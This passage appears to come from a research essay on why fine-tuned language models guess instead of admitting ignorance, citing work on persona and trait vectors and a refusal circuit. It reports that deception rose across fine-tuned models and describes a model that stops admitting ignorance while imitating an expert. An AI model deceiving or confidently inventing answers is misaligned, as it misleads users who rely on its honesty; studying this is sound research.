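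Readiness to guess also does not appear to be one symptom of a generally bad character. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors separately and found that deception rose especially consistently across models, but the extent and nature of the changes varied considerably. Steering with the toxic persona did not add factual errors. However, Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues' trait vectors tend to shift together during fine-tuning, so the traits aren't fully independent. These findings are compatible with a separate trait of guessing, which might work by weakening the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

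A model that guesses readily may be imitating an expert rather than a bluffer. Correct answers to obscure questions most likely come from an expert, so a model trained on them might learn to imitate one without having the knowledge, as in nostalgebraist's explanation of guessing. It could then stop admitting ignorance altogether while its activity hardly moved along the hallucination vector, because the expert it imitates never makes anything up.
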